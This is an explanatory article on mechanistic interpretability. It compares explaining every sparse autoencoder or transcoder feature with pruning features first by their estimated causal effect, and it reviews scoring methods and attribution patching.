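# Choosing which sparse autoencoder features to interpret: causal pruning or full auto-interpretation

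## What features are and why someone has to choose among them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person might recognise. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a neural network computes by looking inside it, builds on features. A single SAE supplies thousands or millions of them, all unlabelled. Researchers mostly use another language model to look at the evidence for a feature and write down what it seems to stand for. Each explanation costs a little money, so researchers have to decide beforehand whether to explain every feature or only those that affect the original model's output.

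### How an SAE produces features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry tends to be high for several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, so each concept has to occupy a direction across many entries. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

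It has two halves. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc measures how far x points in one particular direction, b_enc shifts the result up or down, and the function σ turns small and negative values into zeros. The output is a list much longer than x, with one number per feature, and nearly all of those numbers are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

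x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant. A feature is therefore a direction together with a number for how strongly it is present. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

Training must balance accuracy against sparsity, meaning how few features are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) minimised the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total activation. Later designs control sparsity more directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) kept only the k largest values at each token and set the rest to zero, while *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gave each feature its own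 learned threshold.

A toy example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose the activation vector has two entries, x = (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of x with these directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If the SAE keeps only the largest value, the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly x. The other two features together would also rebuild x exactly, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Both descriptions are equally accurate, but the first is sparser because it uses one feature instead of two. The method assumes that the sparser description is also the more meaningful one.

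Some features are clearly interpretable. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active almost exclusively on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the model's prediction of the letter "s" more than any other prediction, as one would expect if the feature helps the model to continue "let'" or a possessive. The feature wasn't active on all apostrophes, because separate features covered those in "I'll" and "don't".

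### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activation vector at one place in the model, but not how the model computes the next vector from it. Researchers developed a variant, the transcoder, to describe that computation. A transcoder takes the input of a layer's feed-forward block (the MLP, which processes each token separately) and learns to imitate the block's output, again with only a few features active at a time.

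The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends this across the whole model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that layer's block and of every later one. The imitated output of the tenth block is therefore a sum of contributions from features at layers one to ten. Something that the model keeps using over many layers can then appear as one feature, whereas a separate SAE at each layer might give several near-copies. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed (these govern which tokens draw information from which), the direct influence of one feature on another also becomes linear, and they can draw it as a link in a graph.

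However, the graph describes the imitation, which doesn't fully match the original model. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of their test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. When they study a single prompt, they add the missing error back in so that the outputs match, but the imitation and the original may still reach that output in different ways. To check, they alter features and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

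### The number of features

In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. About 7 per cent were dead, meaning they were never active in 10 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues built CLTs with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Publicly available dictionaries have since become large too. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have roughly 16,000 to 1 million features each, of which 10 to 150 are active at a typical token. The Qwen Team's newer *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes a dictionary of about 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of one 27-billion-parameter model, or more than five million features in total. Of these, 50 or 100 per layer are active at each token.

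A prompt's active set is the set of features with non-zero activation on that prompt. *Qwen-Scope* defines this set using only the last token of a text, but tracing a computation requires all the tokens. A feature occurrence is one feature active at one token position, so a mathematics feature that is active on four words of a sentence has four occurrences. With the 100 active features per layer and 64 layers given above, a 20-token prompt has up to 128,000 occurrences. Kim and colleagues note that studies that rely on people to inspect features typically cover around a hundred features.

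### What the explanations are for

One use is reading a circuit, the chain of features through which a model gets from a prompt to an output. Ameisen and colleagues gave their test model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Their graph has paths from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole. Without labels, the graph is only numbered dots and lines. Even with labels, the complete graph is unreadable because a short prompt can produce millions of links, so they keep only the parts that most influence the output. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for.

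Another use is steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction from the activation vector to change what the model does. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The developers ranked the features by activation strength on the faulty answer, found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, and got an all-English answer when they suppressed it. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, steers on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Adding a California feature changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The prompt has nothing to do with California, so the feature isn't in its graph and the user has to search for it by its explanation.

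People also use explanations to search for features. On Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries, visitors can type in a concept and search *Qwen-Scope* and other dictionaries for features whose explanations match it. This search can't find features that have no explanation.

Auditing means looking through a model's features for signs of something dangerous or unwanted. The public demo for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows safety-relevant features of the largest Gemma 3 model. The most ambitious audit would check whether every feature is safe. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces this strategy to *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*. Such an audit needs every feature, whereas the DAG circuit needed only the features active on one line of text.

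### What "full" and "pruned" mean

Full auto-interpretation means having a language model explain features without filtering them by their effect on the output. In practice, people use "full" for at least three different amounts of work. It can mean explaining the whole dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used a language model to explain all 36,864 features from one layer of a small model, SmolLM2, and then arranged the explanations on a map for people to explore. "Full" can also mean explaining every feature that is active on a prompt. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* starts from this set and computes each active transcoder feature's direct effect on the other features and on the output. Or it can mean explaining a random sample that represents the whole dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues used samples of 150 features each to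 compare their dictionaries with other ways of splitting up activations. Such a sample is enough to estimate how explainable a dictionary is on average, but it doesn't help someone who needs a specific feature, such as the California feature.

How much work pruning saves compared with explaining everything depends on whether "everything" means the whole dictionary, the features active on one prompt, or a sample of features. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the whole dictionary would need over five million explanations, the features active on a 20-token prompt at most 128,000, and a sample perhaps 150.

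Causal pruning keeps only the features with the largest estimated effect on a specified output for specified prompts, and explains those. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) give each prompt a budget of K feature occurrences to keep, and test values of K from 50 to 800. Each distinct feature needs only one explanation, however often it occurs. If K is 100 and there are 200 prompts, up to 20,000 occurrences survive, but the number of features to explain may be much lower. The explaining step can be the same in both approaches. Chen and colleagues show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active, as people do when they explain a whole dictionary.

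The features that pruning keeps from a dictionary depend on both the stated output and the stated prompts. One standard test gives the model a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right continuation is "Bob". If the measure is how far the model prefers "Bob" to "Alice", a feature that makes both names more likely by the same amount scores zero, and pruning removes it. The same feature could rank near the top under a measure that includes every possible next word.

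### Being active, being explainable and affecting the output

Whether a feature is active, whether it is explainable, and how much it affects the output are separate questions, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. Running the model once on a text shows whether the feature is active there. Whether it is explainable depends on its pattern of activity across many texts and on who or what is explaining it. Its effect on the output depends on the prompt and the measure, and finding that effect requires intervening on the feature or estimating what an intervention would do.

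In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example of a mismatch between a feature's activity and its effect on the output. The model Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo, Li and Chen ranked features by how closely their activity tracked the behaviour across prompts. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely moved the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although this was a much smaller change to the activation vector. They picked this case after the fact to illustrate that the mismatch can happen, so it doesn't show how often it does. Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate. On their test sentences, they needed about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match how well 100 features chosen by estimated effect reproduced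 the model's output.

An active feature may not be explainable either. Kim and colleagues created a category for features that are active on texts with no coherent pattern. Gao and colleagues measured explainability and effect separately and found that one design choice could move them in opposite directions. When more features were active per token, simple explanations based on word patterns got worse, but removing a single feature affected fewer of the possible next words.

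A good explanation of a feature may cover only its input or only its output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input-based explanations, which describe the texts that activate a feature, from output-based ones, which describe the words it promotes. The two fit together for the apostrophe feature, but that seems to be the less common case. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that most features with reliable explanations of both kinds fall into categories where the two don't simply match. A feature's large effect also isn't necessarily a stable fact about the language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the features with the largest effects often change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

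Chen and colleagues advocate "prune first, interpret later". They argue that most active features have little to do with the behaviour under study, so a researcher should find the relevant ones before generating any explanations. The opposing position is that nobody knows in advance which features, prompts or outputs will matter, so a researcher should explain all the features and choose afterwards.

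## Explaining a feature and scoring the explanation

Whether or not researchers prune first, they depend on auto-interpretation and on scores that are supposed to show whether an explanation is any good.

Researchers used this procedure on neurons, the model's own units, before they used it on SAE features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) showed GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asked for a short explanation. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation, had it guess the neuron's activation at every token of a text, and measured how well the guesses correlated with the real values. This test became known as simulation. They released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

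### From activations to an explanation

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned this into an open-source pipeline for SAE features, whose explanations score much better than those of neurons. They start by running the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recording where each feature is active. The choice of text matters because the method can't explain a feature that is never active in it. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent were never active when the text came in pieces of 256 tokens, compared with 5 per cent for pieces of 1,024 tokens and 1 per cent for text closer to the SAE's training data.

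Next they choose 40 examples of 32 tokens each. On average, examples from a feature's whole activation range gave better scores than the strongest examples alone, which can be misleading. For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range showed that the feature also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader explanation scored 0.93 instead of 0.74 on the detection test described below. Sampling from the whole range sometimes makes the explanation worse. Another feature's strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, but when weaker examples were included, the explainer missed the pattern and produced a vague explanation about prepositions and articles.

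The pipeline then marks the active tokens in each example and lists their strengths. In the sample text "he was over the moon to find", it marks "over the moon", and "moon" has the highest strength. In other samples, it marks "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The explanation for these samples is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, gets the marked examples and is told to describe their shared pattern briefly, without listing several hypotheses. Asking it to reason step by step took longer and didn't noticeably help. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't score much higher either, although the researchers hadn't tuned the prompt for that model. The whole step costs about $200 per million features. Some newer work, such as *SAEExplainer* (2026), trains a model specifically for this step.

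### Testing the explanation on new text

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, illustrated this in 2024 with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. To catch both errors, a test needs texts on which the feature is active and texts on which it isn't.

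Detection is the simplest such test. A second language model, the scorer, gets the explanation and five short texts, and answers 1 for each text where it predicts the feature is active and 0 for the others. In the example that Paulo and colleagues give their scorer, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The texts, with their expected answers, are about the tight end Rob Gronkowski (1), the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* (0), a defensive end (0), which videos can carry ads (0), and two tackles and a guard (1). A defensive end is also a football position, so the expected 0 for that text doesn't quite follow from the explanation.

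The main experiments used 100 texts on which the feature was active, spread evenly over its range of activation strengths, and 100 on which it was inactive. If the scorer correctly labels 80 of the active texts and 90 of the inactive ones, the detection score is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. The median score was about 0.75 for real explanations and 0.51 for randomly assigned ones.

A weakness of detection is that random texts are easy to reject. Few of them contain the word "stop", so the overly broad explanation can score nearly as well as the right one. Fuzzing, a related test, marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. Scores on the two tests can differ widely. One feature, mostly active on "is", had an explanation about verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because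 the scorer could recognise the right kind of word, and 0.43 on detection, because nearly every text contains such a verb.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, separate several ways in which a feature and its explanation can fail to match. Clarity measures whether the explanation is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the researchers compare each one with texts drawn at random from a corpus. If P is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly, then

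clarity = |2P − 1|

Clarity is 0.8 if the written text wins 90 of 100 pairs, and 0 if it wins half of them. One feature in the sample responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Texts written from that explanation didn't reliably activate the feature, so clarity was low.

Responsiveness and purity use existing texts instead. A language model rates each text for whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present, and the researchers discard the middle group. Responsiveness applies the formula above to the remaining two groups. Purity is stricter about what else activates the feature. Going down the list of texts from the strongest activation to the weakest, let p_j be the share of the first j texts that contain the concept, and r_j the share of all the concept's texts found by then. Then

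purity = Σ_j (r_j − r_{j−1}) p_j

Suppose only one text in 100 contains the concept, and it has the third-strongest activation. It activates the feature more strongly than 97 of the other 99 texts, so responsiveness is 0.96. Purity is only 0.33, because two of the three strongest activations come from texts without the concept. The "belt" explanation scored well on both measures, since real texts that activate the feature contain the word.

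Puri and colleagues' explanations averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness and 0.69 for purity on a dictionary of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. All three averages were lower with 65,000 features. The researchers suspect that a larger dictionary splits concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words.

### Feature sensitivity

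When a text that fits the explanation doesn't activate the feature, either the explanation or the feature could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test the feature without using an explanation. They collect 15 texts that activate it, have a language model write ten more like them, and run the new texts through the original model and its SAE. Sensitivity is the fraction of new texts that activate the feature. For a feature active on texts about watermelons, the new texts included a sorbet recipe, a pregnancy craving and a watermelon-eating competition. If seven of the ten activated the feature, its sensitivity would be 0.7.

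In a dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had explanation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check whether flaws in the new texts explained the low sensitivity, human judges compared them with the features' real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that did not activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83 per cent of the texts that did.

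The figure of six per cent of well-explained features may understate the problem, since the researchers had already dropped almost four fifths of their sample. They dropped features that were too rare or that were no longer active once the example was shortened. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. Low sensitivity is a particular worry for audits, because a feature labelled "harmful requests" might miss half of all harmful requests, and detection with random texts would rarely reveal it.

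### How far to trust the scores

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together these choices moved the scores more than the type of SAE did, on all four tests they tried. Detection was the most stable of the four and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Average scores mostly stayed steady, but the scores of individual features didn't. The ten features with the highest detection scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Some variation between corpora is legitimate, since a feature may be specific to one kind of text, but that can't explain differences between two draws from the same corpus. This makes a single score a poor reason to trust one feature over another.

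Fuzzing also has a flaw in how researchers build its test items. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia and found that wrongly marked texts averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for correctly marked ones. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in the wrong texts, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without using the explanation, while language models that used it reached 0.838. On 500 fresh features, another counting rule that wasn't given this number reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

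Chen found no sign that the language models followed the count, and one scorer did about equally well after he removed the cue. In a separate test on ordinary stretches of text, a scorer's guesses had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right explanation and 0.013 when it had another feature's, so explanations do carry information. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little without the score that a rule ignoring the explanation would get on the same items.

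### Where explanations fail

A low score can mean either that the explainer missed a pattern or that the feature never had one. Kim and colleagues built a tool, DECODE, to separate these cases. Users first look for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then judge whether the explanations of the remaining features fit, and finally decide why the bad explanations fail. For each feature, they see 20 example texts, explanations from three language models and three scores for each explanation. They label some features by hand, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest.

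Three experts classified all 16,384 features of a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They judged 45 to 51 per cent of the features to be well explained and 43 to 46 per cent to have no coherent pattern. For only 5 to 9 per cent, they judged that the explainer had missed a pattern in the wording or the context. If that is right, better explainers would fix only a small part of the problem, and most of the rest lies with the SAE.

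Arbitrary splits were rarer still, but they are hard to spot one feature at a time. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The explanation "references to 'state'" was accurate for the second feature, so an expert found the problem only by comparing the two.

Automatic scores alone were poor at identifying the incoherent features. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' judgements with a rule that used only score thresholds, and the rule classified 58 per cent of these features as well explained. A researcher who explains a whole dictionary and keeps the high-scoring features may therefore keep many incoherent ones.

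The exact percentages deserve some caution because each expert gave a final label by hand to only about 90 to 110 features, and the classifier did much worse than the experts on the features they inspected. The reference labels came from one author working with a language model. The largest category of failure is also open to question. Kim and colleagues note that features best understood through their effect on the output may need their own category. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate such a feature could easily mistake it for noise.

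### Input-side and output-side explanations

All the explanations so far are input-side, based on the texts that activate a feature. Some features make sense only from the output side, through the words they promote. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on function words and punctuation, in which Llama could find no pattern. It promoted words like "she", "her" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found another that promotes words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

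*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to explain a feature by its effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into word scores, and takes the highest-scoring words. The second, Token Change, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes a few random texts, and records the words whose scores rise most. A language model then summarises either list. Neither method requires searching a large corpus for texts that activate the feature.

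To test an output-side explanation, they have the model write several texts with the feature turned up, and do the same for two random features. A judge then picks the set that matches the explanation, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. The two output-side methods usually did better on this test, while explanations from activating texts were usually better at predicting inputs. Combining input and output evidence generally worked best on both. For example, one feature is active on texts about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither fact is very informative alone, but together they suggest the feature is about trade wars and bidding wars.

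Output-side evidence can also help find inputs that activate features that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features with no known activating text and built prompts from the words these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the model's main activation vectors, but only 9 per cent of those from its feed-forward blocks.

### DAFI, an agent that seeks both

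*From Input to Output* introduces DAFI, an agent that looks for input explanations, output explanations and the connection between them. For example, if a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", DAFI would describe each side and add the functional explanation that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language.

Each part has its own score and pass mark. To test the input part, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so rates of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.72. To pass, both rates must reach 0.8. The output score is the share of the total increase in word scores that the explanation covers, minus a penalty for words it wrongly describes as promoted. An explanation that covers 0.8 of the increase and has a penalty of 0.2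 scores 0.6, which is above the pass mark of 0.5. A language model grades the functional explanation from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass.

DAFI starts with a guess for each part, checks which scores fail, and gathers more evidence for up to ten rounds. It can fetch example texts from Neuronpedia, or put every word in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The ..." and check which ones activate the feature. The second method suits someone with only a few features to explain, because it doesn't require scanning a whole corpus. After refinement, the template method gave an input score of 88.5 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent when DAFI started from Neuronpedia's examples. The agent also saves and reuses repairs that worked. After 120 features, the share of unseen features on which all three parts passed had risen from 58 to 92 per cent.

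On 100 Gemma Scope features, DAFI had an input score of 91.4 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for SAGE, an earlier agent that explains only inputs. DAFI's output score was 66.7 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for Token Change. The second comparison somewhat overstates DAFI's advantage, because DAFI revises its explanations using the same scores on which the two are compared, while Token Change makes one attempt with less than a hundredth of the tokens.

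Among 215 features for which the agent's explanations passed on both the input and output sides, 29 per cent had the same meaning on each side, such as a feature active on construction materials that promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 64 per cent, the meanings differed but were clearly related. For instance, a feature active on "tourism" promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7 per cent had no apparent connection, as with a feature active on "progress" that promotes British forms such as "whilst". For most features, an input-side explanation therefore gives the right general subject but not the specific effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of explanations by hand, using different categories, and judged 41 per cent to be similar and 13 per cent to be unrelated.

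### High scores and the effect on the output

Detection, clarity, responsiveness, purity and sensitivity all compare a feature's activity with texts without changing the feature, so a high score can't show that the feature affects the output. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score equally well either way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's neuron explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this paper as showing that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their explanations.

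FADE has a fourth measure, faithfulness, that does involve an intervention. The researchers turn the feature up by different amounts and count how many of the model's continuations contain the concept. If R₀ is the share with the feature at zero and R is the highest share they can reach, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

with a minimum of 0. A rise from 10 to 25 per cent gives 0.17, which happens to be the average for the Gemma Scope features that scored 0.78 on responsiveness. A low value doesn't mean that a feature does nothing. With the explanation "function words and punctuation", the pronoun feature would probably score close to zero, even though it clearly promotes "she" and "her".

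Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between the fuzzing scores of input-side explanations and the intervention scores of explanations of a feature's effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two groups of features: those whose activating texts match the words they promote, and those whose effect on the model's writing matches those words. The second group was much better for steering, while the first was relatively ineffective even when the features looked relevant to the concept. Choosing features by how well their explanations fit the input therefore can't replace choosing them by effect.

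An output-side explanation describes what happens when someone turns a feature up, often to a very high value. Even a good one doesn't show whether the feature contributed to the model's answer on a particular prompt.

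## Measuring a feature's effect on the output

To find out whether a feature contributed to an answer, researchers change the feature's activation while the model processes the prompt and compare the new output with the original. They have to choose the prompts, a number that summarises the output, and a value to replace the activation. Each choice can change which features rank highest.

### Output measures and replacement values

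Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how a small model, Pythia-70M, chooses between singular and plural verbs. For a prompt such as "The teacher", their measure is

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

This equals the difference between the two words' logits, which are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Two other common measures are the loss, −log P(correct word), and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next words before (P) and after (Q) the change:

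KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

These measures can disagree. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6, "are" 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and that removing a feature changes these to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. "Is" remains twice as likely as "are", so the verb measure doesn't change. The loss on "is" rises from 0.51 to 0.92, and the KL divergence is 0.23 if we treat all other words as one. KL divergence is never negative, so unlike the other two measures, it doesn't show whether the feature helped or hindered the right answer.

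The replacement value matters just as much. Setting a feature to zero removes it, but zero may be a very unusual value for a feature that is nearly always active. Setting it to its average over many prompts removes only what is specific to the current prompt. In activation patching, the replacement value comes from a second prompt, such as "The teachers". A feature that marks the start of a sentence would have the same value on both prompts, so patching it would show no effect, even if the output depended heavily on it.

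An SAE's rebuilt vector x̂ never quite equals the original x. If researchers feed the model x̂ with one feature missing and compare the result with the original output, the difference includes the effect of the rebuilding error as well as the feature's. Marks and colleagues therefore keep the error as a separate term and add it back, so that setting feature i to zero replaces x with x − f_i d_i, where f_i is the feature's activation and d_i its direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the rebuilt vector with and without the feature.

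### Exact effects and quick estimates

If a feature has activation a on the original prompt and a′ is the replacement, its exact effect is

effect = m(prompt with the feature set to a′) − m(prompt)

Every feature occurrence needs its own run of the model, so the 20-token Qwen prompt described earlier could take 128,000 runs.

Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients. A backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, shows how fast m would change if each feature changed slightly. Multiplying that slope by the size of the intended change gives

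estimate = (∂m/∂a at the original value) × (a′ − a)

One backward pass gives the slopes for all the features. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, or one of each if the replacement is zero and no second prompt is needed. Cross-layer transcoder features need an adapted version of the method because each feature contributes to several layers.

Attribution patching's estimate is exact if m changes linearly with the feature's activation. Suppose instead that a feature adds its activation to m, up to a maximum of 1, and that its activation is 3. Removing the feature lowers m by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

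Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope at several points between the replacement and the original:

estimate = (1/N) Σ (∂m/∂a at αa + (1 − α)a′) × (a′ − a)

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9. (Their printed formula omits the division by N, which changes the scale but not the ranking.) In the example, the ten points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is 1 at the four points below the ceiling and 0 at the other six, so the average slope is 0.4 and the estimated effect is −1.2, much closer to the true −1.

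For 10,000 features at one layer and one pair of prompts, the costs compare as follows.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | 10,002 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 12 | 10 |

Integrated gradients needs more compute when the features sit at many layers, because changing one feature alters those downstream, so each layer needs its own set of passes. Marks and colleagues could use it because their model was small. They found attribution patching accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the first feed-forward block and other early parts of the model.

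### A strong activation with a weak effect

The estimate is the product of a feature's activation and its slope, so a feature with a large activation can still have a small effect. Suppose feature A has an activation of 8 and a slope of 0.01, while feature B has an activation of 0.5 and a slope of −2. Removing A changes m by about −0.08 and removing B changes it by about +1, so B has more than twelve times the effect of A even though its activation is one-sixteenth as large.

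In the Turkey example from Guo and colleagues, a single backward pass would have been enough to reveal the mismatch between the features' effects on the activations and on the output. Removing the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd, but the gradient estimates of their effects on standardised log-probability were 0.012 and 0.224, respectively. The measured changes were similar, at 0.015 and 0.201.

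Both changes were increases, so the 23rd feature had been suppressing "Turkish". A filter that keeps only features whose removal lowers the right answer's score would discard it. Marks and colleagues instead rank features by the absolute size of their effect, which keeps both supporting and opposing features.

Direction also matters when researchers turn a feature up. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a learned direction pointed opposite to a true feature but looked like a good match because the matching procedure ignored signs. Turning the feature up pushed the output into a region that the toy model cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

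### The accuracy of attribution patching

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, checked attribution patching on features of Gemma 2 2B, using KL divergence to measure effects. On a random sample of 1,000 features, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, and more than 0.95 among the top 5 per cent. The correlation was only 0.36 with zero-ablation and 0.19 with mean-ablation, and they couldn't distinguish the mean-ablation figure from zero.

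The two low figures probably rest on far fewer features than the high one, so they may be less worrying than they look for anyone who prunes by attribution and then describes the result in terms of removing features. Sarkar and Deka report a p-value of 0.01 for the correlation of 0.36, which would fit a sample of about 50. With 1,000 features, the same correlation would give a far smaller p-value. The use of KL divergence may also contribute to the low figures. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its slope there is also zero. A method that relies on slopes therefore works badly with it unless researchers take the slope somewhere else, such as on an altered prompt.

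Guo and colleagues got better results when they measured effects on the log-probability of the correct answer. They set single features to zero in four models, and the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where the removal had any effect. The correlation between estimated and measured effects averaged 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 for the two Gemma models. The estimate is therefore much more reliable for the sign of an effect than for its exact size. The low figure for zero-ablation in Sarkar and Deka's study doesn't seem to be a general property of the method.

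The estimated effects of single features may not sum to the effect of removing those features together. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues removed two different sets of ten features. The summed estimates predicted that the answer would become more likely, by 0.18 and 0.32 on their scale, but it became less likely, by 0.14 and 0.07. Pruning removes thousands of features together, so an accurate score for each feature doesn't show that the discarded ones are unimportant as a group.

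Attribution also ranks features less reliably when the changes to them are large. Guo and colleagues steered with features they had already selected, in 28 combinations of model and task, and measured how often attribution ranked first the feature with the largest effect per unit of steering. It did so in all 28 for small steps, but in only 16 when the steps were as large as each feature's highest observed activation, and in 5 at five times that size, where chance would give about 3. Pruning seldom needs such large changes, but people who steer often make them.

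Attribution still beat measures of activity for choosing features to remove. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task on some prompts and removed them on others. In all 28 combinations, removing the features selected by attribution had a larger average effect than removing those selected by correlation with the behaviour. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that, in models where one direction dominates the activations, a ranking can mislead even when its scores are accurate.

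### What causes a feature to fire

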